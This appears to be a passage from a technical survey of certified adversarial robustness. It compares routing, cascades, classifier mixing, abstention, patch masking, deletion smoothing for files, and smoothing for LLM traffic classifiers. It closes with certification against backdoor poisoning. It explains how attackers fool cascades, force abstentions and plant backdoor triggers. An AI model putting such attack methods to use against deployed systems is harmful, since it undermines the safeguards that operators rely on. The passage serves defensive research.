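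Better risk control could remove some of these limitations. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls the average loss in the worst part of the distribution, though its guarantee still needs exchangeable data. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) uses error allowance that the standard rule leaves unused. This might help most with small calibration sets. With 100 images at radius 0.25, for example, the proxy used only 0.99 of its permitted 1.60 points.

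### A smaller gap or a different quantity?

The best argument that these methods close the gap is that a certificate is meant to tell an operator which predictions to trust and how often that trust will be misplaced. Smoothing already accepts a small failure probability, and proxy certificates accept a larger one while still allowing for the worst change to each input. In return, proxy certificates make certification practical for large models that would otherwise run without any guarantee. For auditing a large dataset or screening a high volume of content, a known error rate of 5% may be more useful than a perfect certificate that takes too much computation to run.

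The best argument that these proposals change the quantity being measured is that certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while the new figures need not be. The PRL network scores 88.55% on random perturbations, even though its true robust accuracy is at most 0.71%. Proxy certificates stay much closer to worst-case robustness, but the smoothing certificate used for calibration limits how many of their approvals are backed by proof. At radius 0.14, at most 70.06% of inputs can be approved with a proof, whatever the proxy does.

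For the gap as defined in the first section, the second answer is right. A proxy leaves the classifier unchanged and proves nothing new about any image, so the training and verification gaps stay the same. It does reduce the computation needed to apply an existing certificate to each new input. A researcher who only wants to estimate certified accuracy doesn't need a proxy, because running the full certificate on a few hundred random images is enough.

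## Can a certified model be combined with a more accurate one?

Proxy certificates apply to a single classifier, even when smoothing serves as a fallback. A combined model uses two classifiers, typically a certifiable network and a more accurate one without certificates. Distillation merges two such networks during training, while the designs below keep both at prediction time. These designs can raise clean accuracy considerably, but unless the model is allowed to abstain, none of them certifies more images than its certifiable network does alone.

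### Routing each image to one of two networks

Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, add a selector that decides which network handles each image. The combined model, called ACE, computes

F(x) = S(x)C(x) + (1 − S(x))A(x),

where C is the certifiable network, A is the accurate one, and S(x) is 1 if the selector picks C and 0 if it picks A. The selector can be a separate small network. It can also be a rule that picks C whenever the entropy of C's output is below a threshold, which happens when C puts nearly all its probability on one class.

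When the selector sends an image x to C, a certificate for F needs a proof that, for every x′ in the set, S(x′) = 1 and C(x′) = C(x). The first condition is needed because a small change to the image could alter the selector's choice, just as it could alter a noise level chosen for each image. A proof that A also predicts C(x) for every x′ would remove the need for this condition. But A is usually large and trained without certification in mind, and the instructions for the published code, eth-sri's *ACE*, recommend against trying to certify it.

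In an invented example, the selector sends 400 of 1,000 images to C, which classifies 380 correctly, and 600 to A, which classifies 550 correctly. Clean accuracy is 93%. The verifier proves the prediction for 340 of C's 380 correct answers, and also proves the selector's choice for 300 of those. Certified accuracy is therefore 30%. Checking only the predictions would give 34%, but an attacker might be able to divert the other 40 images to A and fool it there. None of A's 550 correct answers has a guarantee, so an attack could lower accuracy from 93% to as little as 30%.

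Every image that counts towards F's certified accuracy also counts towards C's, so routing cannot raise certified accuracy above C's unless A can also be certified. Routing raises clean accuracy but usually lowers certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues reached 90.1% clean and 27.5% certified accuracy with routing. CC-Dist, the more recent distillation method, reaches 81.59% and 64.43% without it.

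### Why a certificate cannot choose the network

A cascade uses certificates instead of a selector to choose between networks. It tries several certifiable networks in a fixed order and uses the first one that can certify its answer. Each certificate is valid for its own network, but Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that it may not hold for the cascade as a whole.

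The counterexample needs only two networks. At the original image, the first network has no certificate and the second certifies "frog", so the cascade answers "frog" and reports a certificate. At a slightly altered image, the first network certifies "truck", so the cascade answers "truck". Both networks' certificates are correct, but the cascade's certificate is wrong because it doesn't rule out a switch from one network to the other.

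Mangal and colleagues attacked published cascades for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the worst case, a cascade with a supposed certified accuracy of 97% was 11% accurate under attack. The cascades were almost always less robust than their best single member.

Voting is a sound alternative. If networks that have more than half of the votes between them are each certified for the same class, no attack within the ball can change the result. But voting doesn't help combine one certifiable network with one accurate one, because the certifiable network would need more than half of the votes for its certificates to count, and the accurate network could then never change the outcome.

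### How much routing gains on ImageNet

*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) applied routing to randomized smoothing. Like the later dual smoothing method, it smooths both the selector and the classifier and certifies the smaller of the two radii. If the sample doesn't determine which network the selector chooses, the model returns the class both networks predict, or abstains if they disagree.

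The table shows their results with σ = 0.5. The certifiable network is a smoothed ResNet-50, the accurate one is an EfficientNet-B7, and the selector uses an entropy threshold. The last column is a baseline calculated from the first and last rows. It gives the certified accuracy of a model that picks between the networks at random, with the probability set to match the clean accuracy in that row. An attacker cannot influence the random choice, so it needs no certificate.

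| Entropy threshold | Images sent to the smoothed network | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 radius 1 | Certified with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 28.2% | 5.5% |
| 0.2 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 35.8% | 12.9% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 39.2% | 23.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 57.2% | 42.2% | 42.2% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the combined model keeps two thirds of the smoothed network's certificates and loses only 3.4 points of the EfficientNet's clean accuracy. It does far better than routing by coin flip because the images with low entropy are mostly the ones that the smoothed network can certify. Routing helps when the selector can separate these images from the others and the accurate network is much better on the others. The operator can change the threshold after training.

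A better certifiable network can improve results more than routing does. Carlini and colleagues' denoising method, as rerun by Sun and colleagues, reached 52.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 and 74.4% clean accuracy, compared with 35.8% and 75.4% for the routed model, though it used much larger networks than a ResNet-50. The denoised classifier could also serve as the certifiable half of a routed model, but routing would add less because the classifier's clean accuracy is already high.

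At a threshold of 0.1, the routed model classifies 51.8% of images correctly but without a certificate at radius 1, which makes them obvious targets for an attacker. Most of these images go to a network with no robust training, which an attacker can usually fool. Near the threshold, the attacker can also steer an image to whichever network is easier to fool, so accuracy under attack on those images may be lower than it would be for either network alone.

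The instructions for eth-sri's code suggest adversarial training for the accurate network, which would give the uncertified images some empirical protection. This would raise the model's accuracy under attack without raising its certified accuracy, so the training gap would shrink and the verification gap would grow.

### Mixing the two outputs

A selector has to commit to one network. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, instead average the two networks' class probabilities. If g is the accurate network and h the robust one, class i gets the score

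(1 − α)gᵢ(x) + αhᵢ(x),

where α is the weight on the robust network. The method needs no further training.

Nothing is known about how g behaves under attack, so the certificate has to assume the worst, which is that g gives a wrong class a probability of 1 and the correct class 0. This lowers the correct class's lead by 1 − α. If h gives the correct class a lead of at least m everywhere in the perturbation set, h contributes at least αm in its favour. The prediction is therefore safe if αm ≥ 1 − α, or

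m ≥ (1 − α)/α.

The robust network needs a lead of 0.25 throughout the set when α = 0.8, 0.67 when α = 0.6, and 1, or complete certainty, when α = 0.5. Below 0.5, no lead is enough. The argument depends on mixing probabilities because they cannot exceed 1. Raw class scores have no upper limit, so an attacker could make g's contribution arbitrarily large.

Mixing can help because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with two ResNet-18 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially at 8/255. On attacked images that the robust network classified correctly, its top class led the runner-up by a median of 0.933. On clean images that it misclassified, the median lead was 0.378. The normally trained network had an average lead of 0.982 on the clean images it classified correctly.

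Suppose α = 0.7 and both networks behave typically on an image. If the image is clean and only the ordinary network is right, that network contributes 0.3 × 0.982 = 0.29 for the correct class, which outweighs the robust network's 0.7 × 0.378 = 0.26 for the wrong one. Under attack, the ordinary network can contribute at most 0.3 against the correct class, while the robust network contributes 0.7 × 0.933 = 0.65 for it. In the experiment, accuracy under a PGD attack on the whole mixture rose from near zero to over 30%, two thirds of the robust network's own accuracy, around α = 0.5.

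Those leads come from attacks, so they prove nothing. For a certificate, h needs guaranteed leads. If each of its class probabilities has a Lipschitz constant of L, the certified radius is

r = (m − (1 − α)/α)/(2L),

where m is now the lead at the image itself. Mixing subtracts a fixed amount from the lead, so with m = 0.9 and α = 0.8 the radius shrinks by 28%.

The cost is higher when h is a smoothed classifier. If its top two classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the radius becomes

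r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(αp₁) − Φ⁻¹(αp₂ + 1 − α)).

For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the certified radius is 1.16 without mixing and 0.41 with mixing at α = 0.8. At that α, the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α), or 0.42, even if p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0.

Using less noise also raises clean accuracy, so Bai and colleagues compared a mixture with a plain smoothed classifier whose lower noise level gave it the same clean accuracy. With the smoothing formula above, the plain classifier certified more CIFAR-10 images. With the looser Lipschitz formula for both, the mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. They conclude that smoothed classifiers are poorly suited to mixing because their predictions far from the original image are often correct but have low confidence.

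*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) reports more optimistic results. It tunes α and σ together for each radius, and the resulting curve extends to much larger radii than that of a single smoothed model with the same clean accuracy. However, each point on the curve can come from a different mixture, and a deployed system can use only one. The paper also notes that a better ordinary network allows a larger α at the same clean accuracy, so progress on ordinary networks indirectly improves the certificates.

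### HyCAS: both kinds of robustness in one architecture

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines certified and empirical techniques in a single architecture, HyCAS. HyCAS replaces each convolutional layer with three parallel streams. One is a convolution scaled so that it cannot magnify changes in its input, another uses randomly drawn filters, and the third removes fine, high-frequency detail before convolving. Each stream also adds a randomly masked copy of its features to the originals, which can at most double a change. A weighted average then merges the streams.

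HyCAS has two certificates, one of which uses ordinary smoothing over noisy copies of the image. The other averages the class scores over the network's internal randomness, then divides the top class's lead over the runner-up by 4 to get the certified radius. This is valid if the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Ten stacked blocks could magnify a change 1,024 times, so the training procedure scales down the last layer to restore the limit, which shrinks the leads by the same factor.

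The table compares HyCAS with adaptive randomized smoothing (ARS), generally the strongest rival that Dhar and colleagues tested, and with the denoising method, which they left out of their comparison.

| Data | Method | Clean | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ2 radius 1 | ℓ2 radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | HyCAS, σ = 0.25 | 85.4% | 56.7% | 36.5% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | HyCAS, σ = 0.5 | 80.7% | 54.8% | 36.8% | 12.5% |
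| CIFAR-10 | ARS, σ = 0.5 | 78.4% | 50.2% | 31.8% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | HyCAS, σ = 0.25 | 72.3% | 55.6% | 40.7% | 5.4% |
| ImageNet | HyCAS, σ = 0.5 | 69.2% | 53.9% | 41.1% | 24.8% |
| ImageNet | ARS, σ = 0.5 | 68.1% | 50.3% | 39.1% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Denoising, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |

The certified comparisons use the same norm and radii for every method, but at least one baseline looks too weak. Dhar and colleagues give ordinary smoothing a certified accuracy on ImageNet of at most 36.8% at radius 0.5 and 0% at radius 1, while Cohen and colleagues reported 49% and 37% in 2019. The denoising method also has much higher certified accuracy than HyCAS at both radii.

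The largest radii at σ = 0.25 are hard to explain. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing at this noise level cannot certify a radius above about 0.95, so the 36.5% at radius 1 must come from the other certificate. That certificate requires a lead of 8 for a radius of 2, which is equivalent to a lead of 4 in a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Lai and colleagues never saw a lead above 2.0 in their Lipschitz networks.

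The published certification procedure also calculates both radii and returns the larger one with its label. The two certificates apply to different classifiers: one takes a vote over noisy images, and the other uses scores from the image without added noise. Choosing between them for each image has the same flaw as a cascade, because each certificate is valid only for a system that always uses the corresponding classifier.

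The certified and empirical results for HyCAS use different norms and radii. In an experiment that added its components one at a time on CIFAR-10, the complete model had 44.3% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.75 and 70.1% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The 25.8-point difference understates the gap, because an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 to cover that ℓ∞ ball. HyCAS certifies only 23.4% at the smaller radius of 1.5, so the gap for the same perturbation set is at least 46.7 points.

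Even that figure may not come from a single trained network. Dhar and colleagues describe two training procedures, one using Gaussian noise for the certificates and one using attacked images for the empirical tests. On HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, clean accuracy reaches 97.2% in the certified results and 74.6% in the attack results, which suggests that different networks produced them. The attacks also kept the internal noise fixed while constructing each adversarial example, although the network draws new noise when it classifies that example. An attacker who averaged over many draws might succeed more often.

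In Dhar and colleagues' component experiment, every addition improved both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy rose by 11.9 points and accuracy under attack by 12.6, so the gap between them barely changed. The paper also describes a trade-off in which empirical robustness falls as the certified radius grows. However, its curves plot both accuracies against perturbation size, and both must fall as the perturbation grows, so the curves do not show that one kind of robustness reduces the other. The clearer trade-off is with clean accuracy, which fell by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 when σ rose from 0.25 to 0.5. HyCAS also takes about 15 times as long per pass as the network it modifies.

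### Certifying that the model answers correctly or abstains

A model that can abstain can offer a weaker guarantee. It is robust with detection at an image x if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version of x in the perturbation set, either gives the correct class or abstains. An attack may then make the model abstain but cannot make it give a wrong answer. Abstaining on a clean image counts as an error, so a model that always abstains scores zero.

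Any certifiable classifier can become such a detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a classifier robust at radius ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier's answer is constant within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image x by up to ε, and the detector accepts the result x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier must give the midpoint the same class as x̂, because the detector accepted x̂, and the same class as x, because it is robust at x. The accepted answer is therefore correct.

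For example, CC-Dist's 64.43% certified accuracy at 2/255 gives a detector with 64.43% accuracy at 4/255. However, the detector also rejects clean images without a certificate, so clean accuracy drops from 81.59% to 64.43%. The verifier must run on every input.

The reverse also holds. Given a detector robust at ε, Tramèr builds a classifier robust at ε/2 as follows:

1. Run the detector on the received image x̂, and return its answer if it gives one.
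2. If it abstains, search the ball of radius ε/2 around x̂ for any input that the detector accepts, and return the answer for that input.

If x̂ is within ε/2 of a clean image x on which the detector is robust, the search must succeed, because x is in the ball and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, so the detector classifies it correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

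The search is usually intractable for a neural network, so the classifier is impractical. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computation does. A claim of 90% robust detection at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a claim of 90% robust classification at 4/255.

He applied this check to 14 published empirical detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector was reported to reach 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a radius of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks not designed to evade detection, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

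The theorem is less informative for certified models, because unlimited computation could already certify any network that is truly robust. Still, the published results fit it closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, while a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. Abstention therefore gained about as much as halving the radius would, and comparing a detector with a classifier at the same radius makes that gain look like better robustness.

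### What an attacker gains by forcing abstentions

An attacker can make the detector built from a certifiable classifier abstain more easily than they can fool it. To prevent forced abstentions, the classifier must be constant within ε/2 of every point the attacker can reach, which means within 3ε/2 of the clean image. In the CC-Dist example, the detector is guaranteed not to abstain under an attack of up to 4/255 only on images certified at 6/255. The share of such images is probably well below 64%, since the best networks certify about 40% at 8/255.

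Whether this matters depends on what happens after an abstention. A clinic can pass an unclear scan to a doctor, but a moving vehicle may need an answer immediately. Human review also has limited capacity. If a service normally abstains on 500 of its 10,000 daily images and its staff can review 1,000, an attacker who forces another 1,000 abstentions a day adds 500 images to the backlog each day.

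If the operator sends the rejected images to an accurate model without certificates, the guarantee that made abstention useful is lost. This is because an attacker can look for a single altered image that makes the certified model abstain and also fools the second model.

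## Can certificates cover changes other than small pixel noise?

The certificates discussed so far cover a norm ball around an image, but stickers, rotations and edited text fall far outside any ball of practical size. Researchers have therefore built certificates for these specific kinds of change. For stickers and edited files, certified accuracy can come much closer to clean accuracy than it does for ℓ∞ noise.

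### What a norm ball leaves out

A network with perfect certified accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 could still fail on every road sign with a sticker, because a 5 × 5 sticker can change 75 values in a colour image by up to 1 each. Small camera movements can also fall outside that radius. If an image has a sharp vertical edge between black and white and the camera moves sideways by one pixel, the values along the edge change from 0 to 1, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1, about 32 times the radius. On a 32 × 32 colour image, this shift changes 96 values and gives an ℓ2 distance of 9.8, while brightening the whole image by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 distance of 5.5.

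Enlarging the ball isn't enough to cover other kinds of change. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same plain grey picture, so no classifier could be robust on images of two different classes.

Norms suit text and code even less. Inserting one byte near the start of a file shifts everything after it, and norms can't compare inputs of different lengths. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) point out a different problem with counting changed words. "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word, so a certificate covering every one-word change would require the same answer for both.

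### Rotation, brightness and blur

The usual solution is to measure these changes by the parameters of the transformation. A rotation has one parameter, its angle, so the rotated versions of an image form a curve in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR images, and the verifier only has to cover that curve.

One way to do this is to divide the range of angles into short pieces. Rotating a 32 × 32 image by 0.005° moves even the corner pixels by less than 0.002 of a pixel width, so with ordinary interpolation between pixels, no value changes by more than 0.7/255. An ordinary ℓ∞ certificate at radius 1/255, centered on the image rotated to the middle of a piece 0.01° wide, therefore covers every angle in that piece. Covering a range of ±30° takes 6,000 such certificates. Branch and bound can use wider pieces where the network's top class leads by a large margin. Splitting is practical here because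 only one angle varies, whereas it would be impractical over 3,072 independent pixel values.

Randomized smoothing can also add its noise to a transformation's parameter. For brightness, the classifier adds one random amount to all the pixel values, repeats this many times and takes a vote. If σ = 0.2 and the top class gets 99% of the votes, the usual formula certifies any uniform brightness change of up to 0.47. Independent noise on each pixel, with the same σ and the same vote, gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.47, which covers a uniform change of only about 2/255.

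The formula requires changes to add up exactly, so that brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3. Brightness changes don't meet this requirement where pixel values are cut off at pure black or white. Rotations don't add up exactly because each one interpolates between pixels and blurs the image slightly, so a valid certificate must allow for that error. Gaussian blurs do add up, in the squares of their widths, but a width can't be negative, so the noise needs a different distribution and the radius needs a different formula.

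With only one parameter, an attacker and a verifier can both search almost the whole range, so the verification gap should nearly vanish if the range is split into enough pieces. This becomes less practical as parameters are combined, since splitting three parameters into 6,000 pieces each would require more than 200 billion certificates.

### Several norms at once

Multi-norm certified training covers the union of several balls, for example an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞ and an ℓ2 ball of radius ε₂. For a neuron in the first layer with weights w, the largest possible change to its input is

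max(ε∞‖w‖₁, ε₂‖w‖₂),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ is their Euclidean length. Interval bound propagation (IBP) can start from this limit and continue through the later layers as usual. The resulting loss covers both norms in a single pass.

IBP's bounds are loose for the ℓ2 part. If a 3 × 3 filter over three colours has 27 weights of equal size a, an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 can move its output by up to 0.21a, and an ℓ2 change of 0.5 can move it by up to 2.6a. An ℓ2 attacker has to divide that change among all the positions in the image, but IBP computes its bounds as if every neuron could reach its limit at the same time, so training penalises the network for attacks that cannot happen.

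Adding a second norm enlarges the perturbation set without reducing its dimension, so there is no reason to expect a smaller gap between certified and empirical robustness. Certified accuracy for the union of the two sets cannot exceed that for the harder norm alone. Certificates designed for one norm can also be very weak for another, as the ℓ2 network BRONet's were for ℓ∞ changes.

### Masking out a patch

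An adversarial patch is a small region of an image, such as a printed sticker, whose pixels the attacker can change at will. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies against patches by hiding parts of the image, and it works with any classifier without modifying it.

The defender assumes a maximum patch size and prepares a set of masks so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. On an image n pixels wide, with patches up to p pixels wide and k mask positions along each axis, neighbouring masks are s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ pixels apart, and each mask is p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and k = 6, this gives 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels.

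Suppose a sticker on a stop sign makes the network read "speed limit", and only mask 14 hides the sticker completely. PatchCleanser proceeds as follows:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks in turn. With mask 14 the network answers "stop". With mask 20, which leaves part of the sticker visible, it answers "yield". With the other 34 it answers "speed limit".
2. The answers disagree, so it examines the two minority answers. It keeps mask 20 in place and adds every mask in turn. When it adds mask 14, the sticker disappears and the answer changes to "stop". The answers under mask 20 are inconsistent, so PatchCleanser rejects "yield".
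3. It keeps mask 14 in place and again adds every mask. The sticker is already hidden, and all the answers are "stop". PatchCleanser returns "stop".

It would have returned the shared answer if all the answers had agreed in the first round, and the majority answer if no minority answer had survived the second round.

To certify a clean image, the verifier checks that the network gives the correct label under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks this takes 666 predictions. If all are correct, no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer:

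- A wrong answer can't be unanimous in the first round, because the mask that hides the patch gives the correct label.
- A wrong minority answer can't survive the second round, because adding that mask restores the correct label.
- A wrong majority can't win by default, because the correct answer would then be in the minority and would survive the second round.

The attacker can put anything in the patch, but a mask that covers the patch removes its content, so only the patch's position matters. A 32-pixel patch has 37,249 possible positions in a 224-pixel image, and the 666 predictions cover them all without any relaxation of the network.

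On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, a vision transformer with this defence had 62.1% certified accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy, compared with 84.8% clean accuracy without the defence. The best earlier defence had 26.0% certified accuracy, mainly because it needed networks that process small regions separately. On CIFAR-10, with a 2.4% patch, the transformer had 98.7% clean and 89.1% certified accuracy. Classifying an ImageNet image took about 0.67 seconds. A version with fewer, larger masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%.

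Xiang and colleagues ran no attacks, since certified accuracy is already a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, attacked 500 ImageNet images and tested PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, on them. With 32-pixel patches, PatchCURE classified 62.2% of the attacked images correctly, while its certified accuracy on the clean test set was 53.4%. With 16-pixel patches, the figures were 67.6% and 63.5%. The gaps of about 9 and 4 points are rough because the two sets of images differ and a sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 points.

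### When the mask hides the evidence

Masking works less well if the class depends on one small detail. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser with an ordinary ResNet-50 certified only 4.8% of German traffic signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A mask over the centre hides the digits that distinguish 30, 50 and 80 speed-limit signs. On a smaller network, masks at the border led to error rates of about 3%, while the four central masks led to rates of 50% to 59%.

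To fix this, they train on signs hidden by random pairs of the defence's masks, choosing central positions more often. The table compares the two ways of training the ResNet-50, with the same defence and 2,000 test images.

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Verification gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% | 69.8 |
| With masks | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% | 25.7 |

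Training with masks improved both robustness measures, much as certified training makes a network easier to verify, but it lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. The remaining gap may be smaller than 25.7 points, because the attack targeted the network without its masking defence, and an attacker who took the masks into account might succeed more often.

Certified detection gives a weaker guarantee and raises a warning if any single mask changes the prediction. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) found that the share of images certified was much closer to the defense's success rate under real attacks for ImageNet than for CIFAR-100 or traffic signs. As with other detectors, an attacker can still force warnings.

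*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, with only one round of masking. It proves that k masks hide any patch, but not that the method then returns the correct label. If the masked images get different labels, the method returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if there is none. Suppose six of 36 masks hide a patch, so k = 6. If an attacker lets one more masked image get the correct label and gives the other 29 the same wrong label, the correct label appears seven times and the method returns the wrong one. The 75.5% should not count as certified accuracy until a proof rules out such attacks.

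PatchCleanser's certificate also requires a clean starting image. If a patch has already made the network misclassify the image, the masked versions can't all produce the same prediction as the unmasked one, because one of them restores the original label. PatchCleanser therefore can't certify the image, even when it recovers the correct label. *MRCert* solves this by applying up to four masks and determining whether the image already contains a patch. It correctly classified and certified 35.1% of the ImageNet images that the undefended network misclassified because of a 16-pixel patch, while PatchCURE certified none. However, certified accuracy on clean images fell from 63.5% to 57.8%.

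### Deleting bytes to certify edits

For files and text, the natural measure of a change is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. RS-Del certifies robustness within an edit distance by randomized smoothing with deletions instead of Gaussian noise. It removes each byte of a file with probability q, classifies what is left, repeats this many times and takes a vote over the results.

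Deletion also protects against insertions and substitutions, because it may remove the bytes that the attacker added or changed. Suppose the attacker makes r edits. With probability at least q^r, the random deletions remove every trace of them, and what remains could equally have come from the original file. In all other cases, the certificate assumes the worst. If the winning class has a share μ of the votes on the original file, its share on the edited file is at least

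μ − 1 + q^r.

For two classes, the prediction is safe as long as this is above one half, so the certified radius is ln(1.5 − μ)/ln q, rounded down.

At a deletion rate of q, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most ln(0.5)/ln q, which is 138 bytes when q = 99.5%. In tests on Windows programs at that rate, Huang and colleagues measured a median radius of 137 bytes, so the deletion rate, not the network's uncertainty, limited the radius for most files. The classifier saw only one byte in 200, yet its clean accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. Certified accuracy at 128 bytes was 91%, using about a thousand predictions per file. Raising q to 99.9% increased the median radius to 688 bytes but reduced clean accuracy to 83.7%. On a second collection of programs, clean accuracy fell to 86.9% even at q = 99%.

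A distance of 128 bytes is only about 0.05% of a typical file in the test set, but it can matter, since 83% of the matches from a widely used set of malware detection rules were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes. Four of six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits succeeded less often against RS-Del than against the undefended model. Most of the six attacks went well beyond the certified distance, so they don't measure the gap at 128 bytes. That gap is at most 5.5 points, because accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy.

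The table compares these results with those of CC-Dist, the distillation method for ℓ∞ noise. A dash means nobody reported an attack with the same limits.

| Change | Data | Method | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 2.4% of image | CIFAR-10 | PatchCleanser | 98.7% | – | 89.1% |
| Patch, 2% of image | ImageNet | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| Patch, 2.4% of image | Traffic signs | PatchCleanser, trained with masks | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |
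| 128 edited bytes | Windows programs | RS-Del | 96.5% | – | 91% |
| ℓ∞ noise, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |

CC-Dist has the smallest verification gap, but only because its accuracy under attack is low. The total gap gives a fairer comparison. For ℓ∞ noise at 8/255, the best empirical models on CIFAR-10 are more than 30 points ahead of the best certified ones. For patches on CIFAR-10, even a perfect classifier would be only 10.9 points ahead of PatchCleanser, and for 128 edited bytes it would be 9 points ahead of RS-Del. Both methods can use accurate networks because they do not depend on the network's internal structure and they preserve most of the input's useful information.

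### Language models

The same formula may explain why certificates for language models cover so few changed tokens (the words or word fragments a model reads). To certify one changed token, RS-Del must delete at least 50% of the prompt. For five tokens it must delete at least 87%, and for ten at least 93%, which leaves about seven tokens of a 100-token prompt. Deleting this much does far more damage to a short question than to a program of several hundred kilobytes. The vote also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which suits classification but not free text.

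Restricting the attacker makes certification easier. Huang and colleagues cite methods that assume the attacker can only replace words with synonyms. This excludes changes such as "likes" to "hates", but it also excludes any attack that adds or removes words.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certified two models with eight billion parameters each, a size that bound-based verifiers have not reached. The models read a description of network traffic and classify it as normal or as a type of attack. The certificate covers changes to the 14 to 27 numbers in the description that an attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and ports. It does not cover changes to the wording of the prompt or arbitrary token changes.

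Smoothing adds Gaussian noise only to the controllable numbers. The table shows the share of inputs certified at σ = 0.25 against a change of up to 0.05, measured after scaling, in every controllable number.

| Data | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, default training | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| RT-IoT2022, more noisy training copies | 65.5% | 64.9% |

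Each certificate took 220 passes through the model. Certifying 120 to 168 inputs at three noise levels took one to two hours on one GPU, or roughly 7 to 20 seconds per certificate.

Li also tested attacks designed on a different model. Under these attacks, Qwen3-8B still correctly classified 91.4% of the CIC-IDS-2018 inputs that it had classified correctly without an attack. Its accuracy without an attack was 79%, so it classified about 72% of all inputs correctly under attack, 17 points above the certified share. Attacks designed on Qwen3-8B itself would probably narrow that gap.

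A smaller perturbation set didn't always help. Restricting the noise to certain features raised certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 by 4 to 19 points over models trained and smoothed with noise on every feature. But on HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was 99% with noise on every feature and 82% with restricted noise. In these experiments, stability under the noise mattered at least as much as choosing the right features.

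### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also alter the data before training. In a backdoor attack, they change some training examples so that the trained model makes a mistake whenever an input contains a chosen trigger. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set separate limits on how many examples the attacker can alter and on how much each example, its label and the test input can change.

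The defence trains thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the data with added noise, and takes their vote. The certificate depends on how much the attacker can shift the distribution of these noisy samples. An f-divergence measures such a shift. One example is total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event.

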